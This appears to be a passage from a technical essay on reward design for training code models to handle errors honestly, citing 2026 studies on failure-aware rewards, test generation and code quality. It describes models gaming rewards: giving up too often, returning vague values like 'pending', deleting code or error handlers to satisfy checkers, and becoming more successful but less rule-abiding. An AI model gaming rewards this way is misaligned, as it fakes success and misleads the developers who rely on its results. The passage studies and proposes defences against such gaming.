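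Penalizing false success can make raising an error a better choice than swallowing it when a model's code may not work. Suppose a correct result scores 1, raising an error scores 0.2 and a false success scores -1. If swallowing an error gives the right result with probability *p*, it scores *p* - (1 - *p*) on average, which is better than raising the error only when *p* is above 0.6. Ordinary tests give 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else, so swallowing the error never scores worse than raising it.

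*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) gives models the highest reward for success, a lower one for honestly admitting failure, and the lowest for an error. Models learned to give up selectively on navigation, mathematics and Minesweeper while still performing well, and nobody had to label which problems were too hard. The experiments didn't include code.

A model can game this reward by giving up too often. With the figures above, whenever its chance of solving the task was below 60%, it would score higher by writing code that always raises an error. Developers can prevent this by rewarding an honest error only when the injected fault makes success impossible, and only if the code also passes the ordinary tests. A model could also write code that always returns something vague, such as "pending". Mehta and Chen faced a similar problem when training a model to read charts, and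 gave no reward to answers that offered two alternative values. For `place_order`, a test can accept "pending" only when no payment attempt gets a reply.

Mehta and Chen also used a reward that resembles a penalty for false success when they trained one version of their model to carry out office tasks in a simulated company. A language model graded the trained model's reply and the final state of the company's files, messages and other records. Any unrequested change reduced the reward to zero or below. On AutomationBench, a separate benchmark of such tasks, the share of tasks in which the model broke at least one rule fell from 37.3% to 32.5%.

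Another version, trained to answer questions about documents, had no such penalty. It also completed more AutomationBench tasks than before, but the share in which it broke a rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. The two versions trained on different tasks, so the penalty may not fully explain the contrast. Still, the result suggests that a model can become less careful while becoming more successful unless the reward covers both. These were actions by an agent, and code that a model writes might not show the same pattern.

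### Where the failure tests would come from

Training needs far more tests than people can write by hand, so developers increasingly have models write them. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's researchers generated several candidate tests for each task and chose among them by majority vote. This is a sensible way to remove random mistakes, but it could work poorly for tests of failure behaviour. If most candidates expected `pay` to return "paid" after a failed charge, the vote would keep that mistake.

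Other methods reward a test-writing model directly. *CVeDRL* (2026) rewards it more for running more branches of the code, with extra weight on difficult ones. This should produce more tests that reach error handlers, though not necessarily tests that check what the handlers do. *ExecCritic* (2026) addresses that problem by rewarding tests that accept correct patches and reject wrong ones. As with SWEPATCHTEST, its usefulness for error handling would depend on whether the patch labels take failures into account.

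The contest study with Qwen3-32B instead built its tests from mistakes. A model wrote nearly correct programs, and the researchers looked for tests that the reference solution passed and at least one of these programs failed. They then chose a set of tests that caught different mistakes. The new tests accounted for about four fifths of the improvement. Adding a small reward for passing only some of them raised the score by another half a point, to 68.4%. For error handling, the nearly correct programs could be handler mutants, such as a version of `place_order` without the refund, and the tests would have to inject the faults that reveal them.

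Developers' own exception tests are another source, since a test that expects an exception fails code that swallows it. Zhong and colleagues used such tests to specify what a model should write. They note that most earlier research on models and exceptions aimed instead to find places where a program might throw an exception and add code to catch it. A reward based on that aim would count every unhandled exception as a defect, so it would favour `pay` over a version that passed the error on.

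Rewarding code for avoiding the patterns that a static checker looks for would take fewer resources, but evidence from other kinds of code quality suggests that models would game it. In *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to teach small models to fix security problems in scripts. They warn about failures such as a model deleting most or all of a script, which removes the useful code along with the security problems. Similarly, a model rewarded for writing code with no empty error handlers could delete the handlers or put a meaningless statement in each one.

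*Beyond Passing Tests* found the same pattern in its review of 628 studies of code quality. Optimising a single automatic measure led to fixes that satisfied the checker but not human reviewers, and led models trained with reinforcement learning to write trivial code. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality besides the one they targeted. In the review's own experiments, repeatedly fixing a static analyser's warnings lowered one model's score on a stricter version of HumanEval by almost ten points. Anyone who trains a model on failure handling should therefore also measure how often its code works when nothing fails, and whether the model has started adding handlers for errors that cannot happen.
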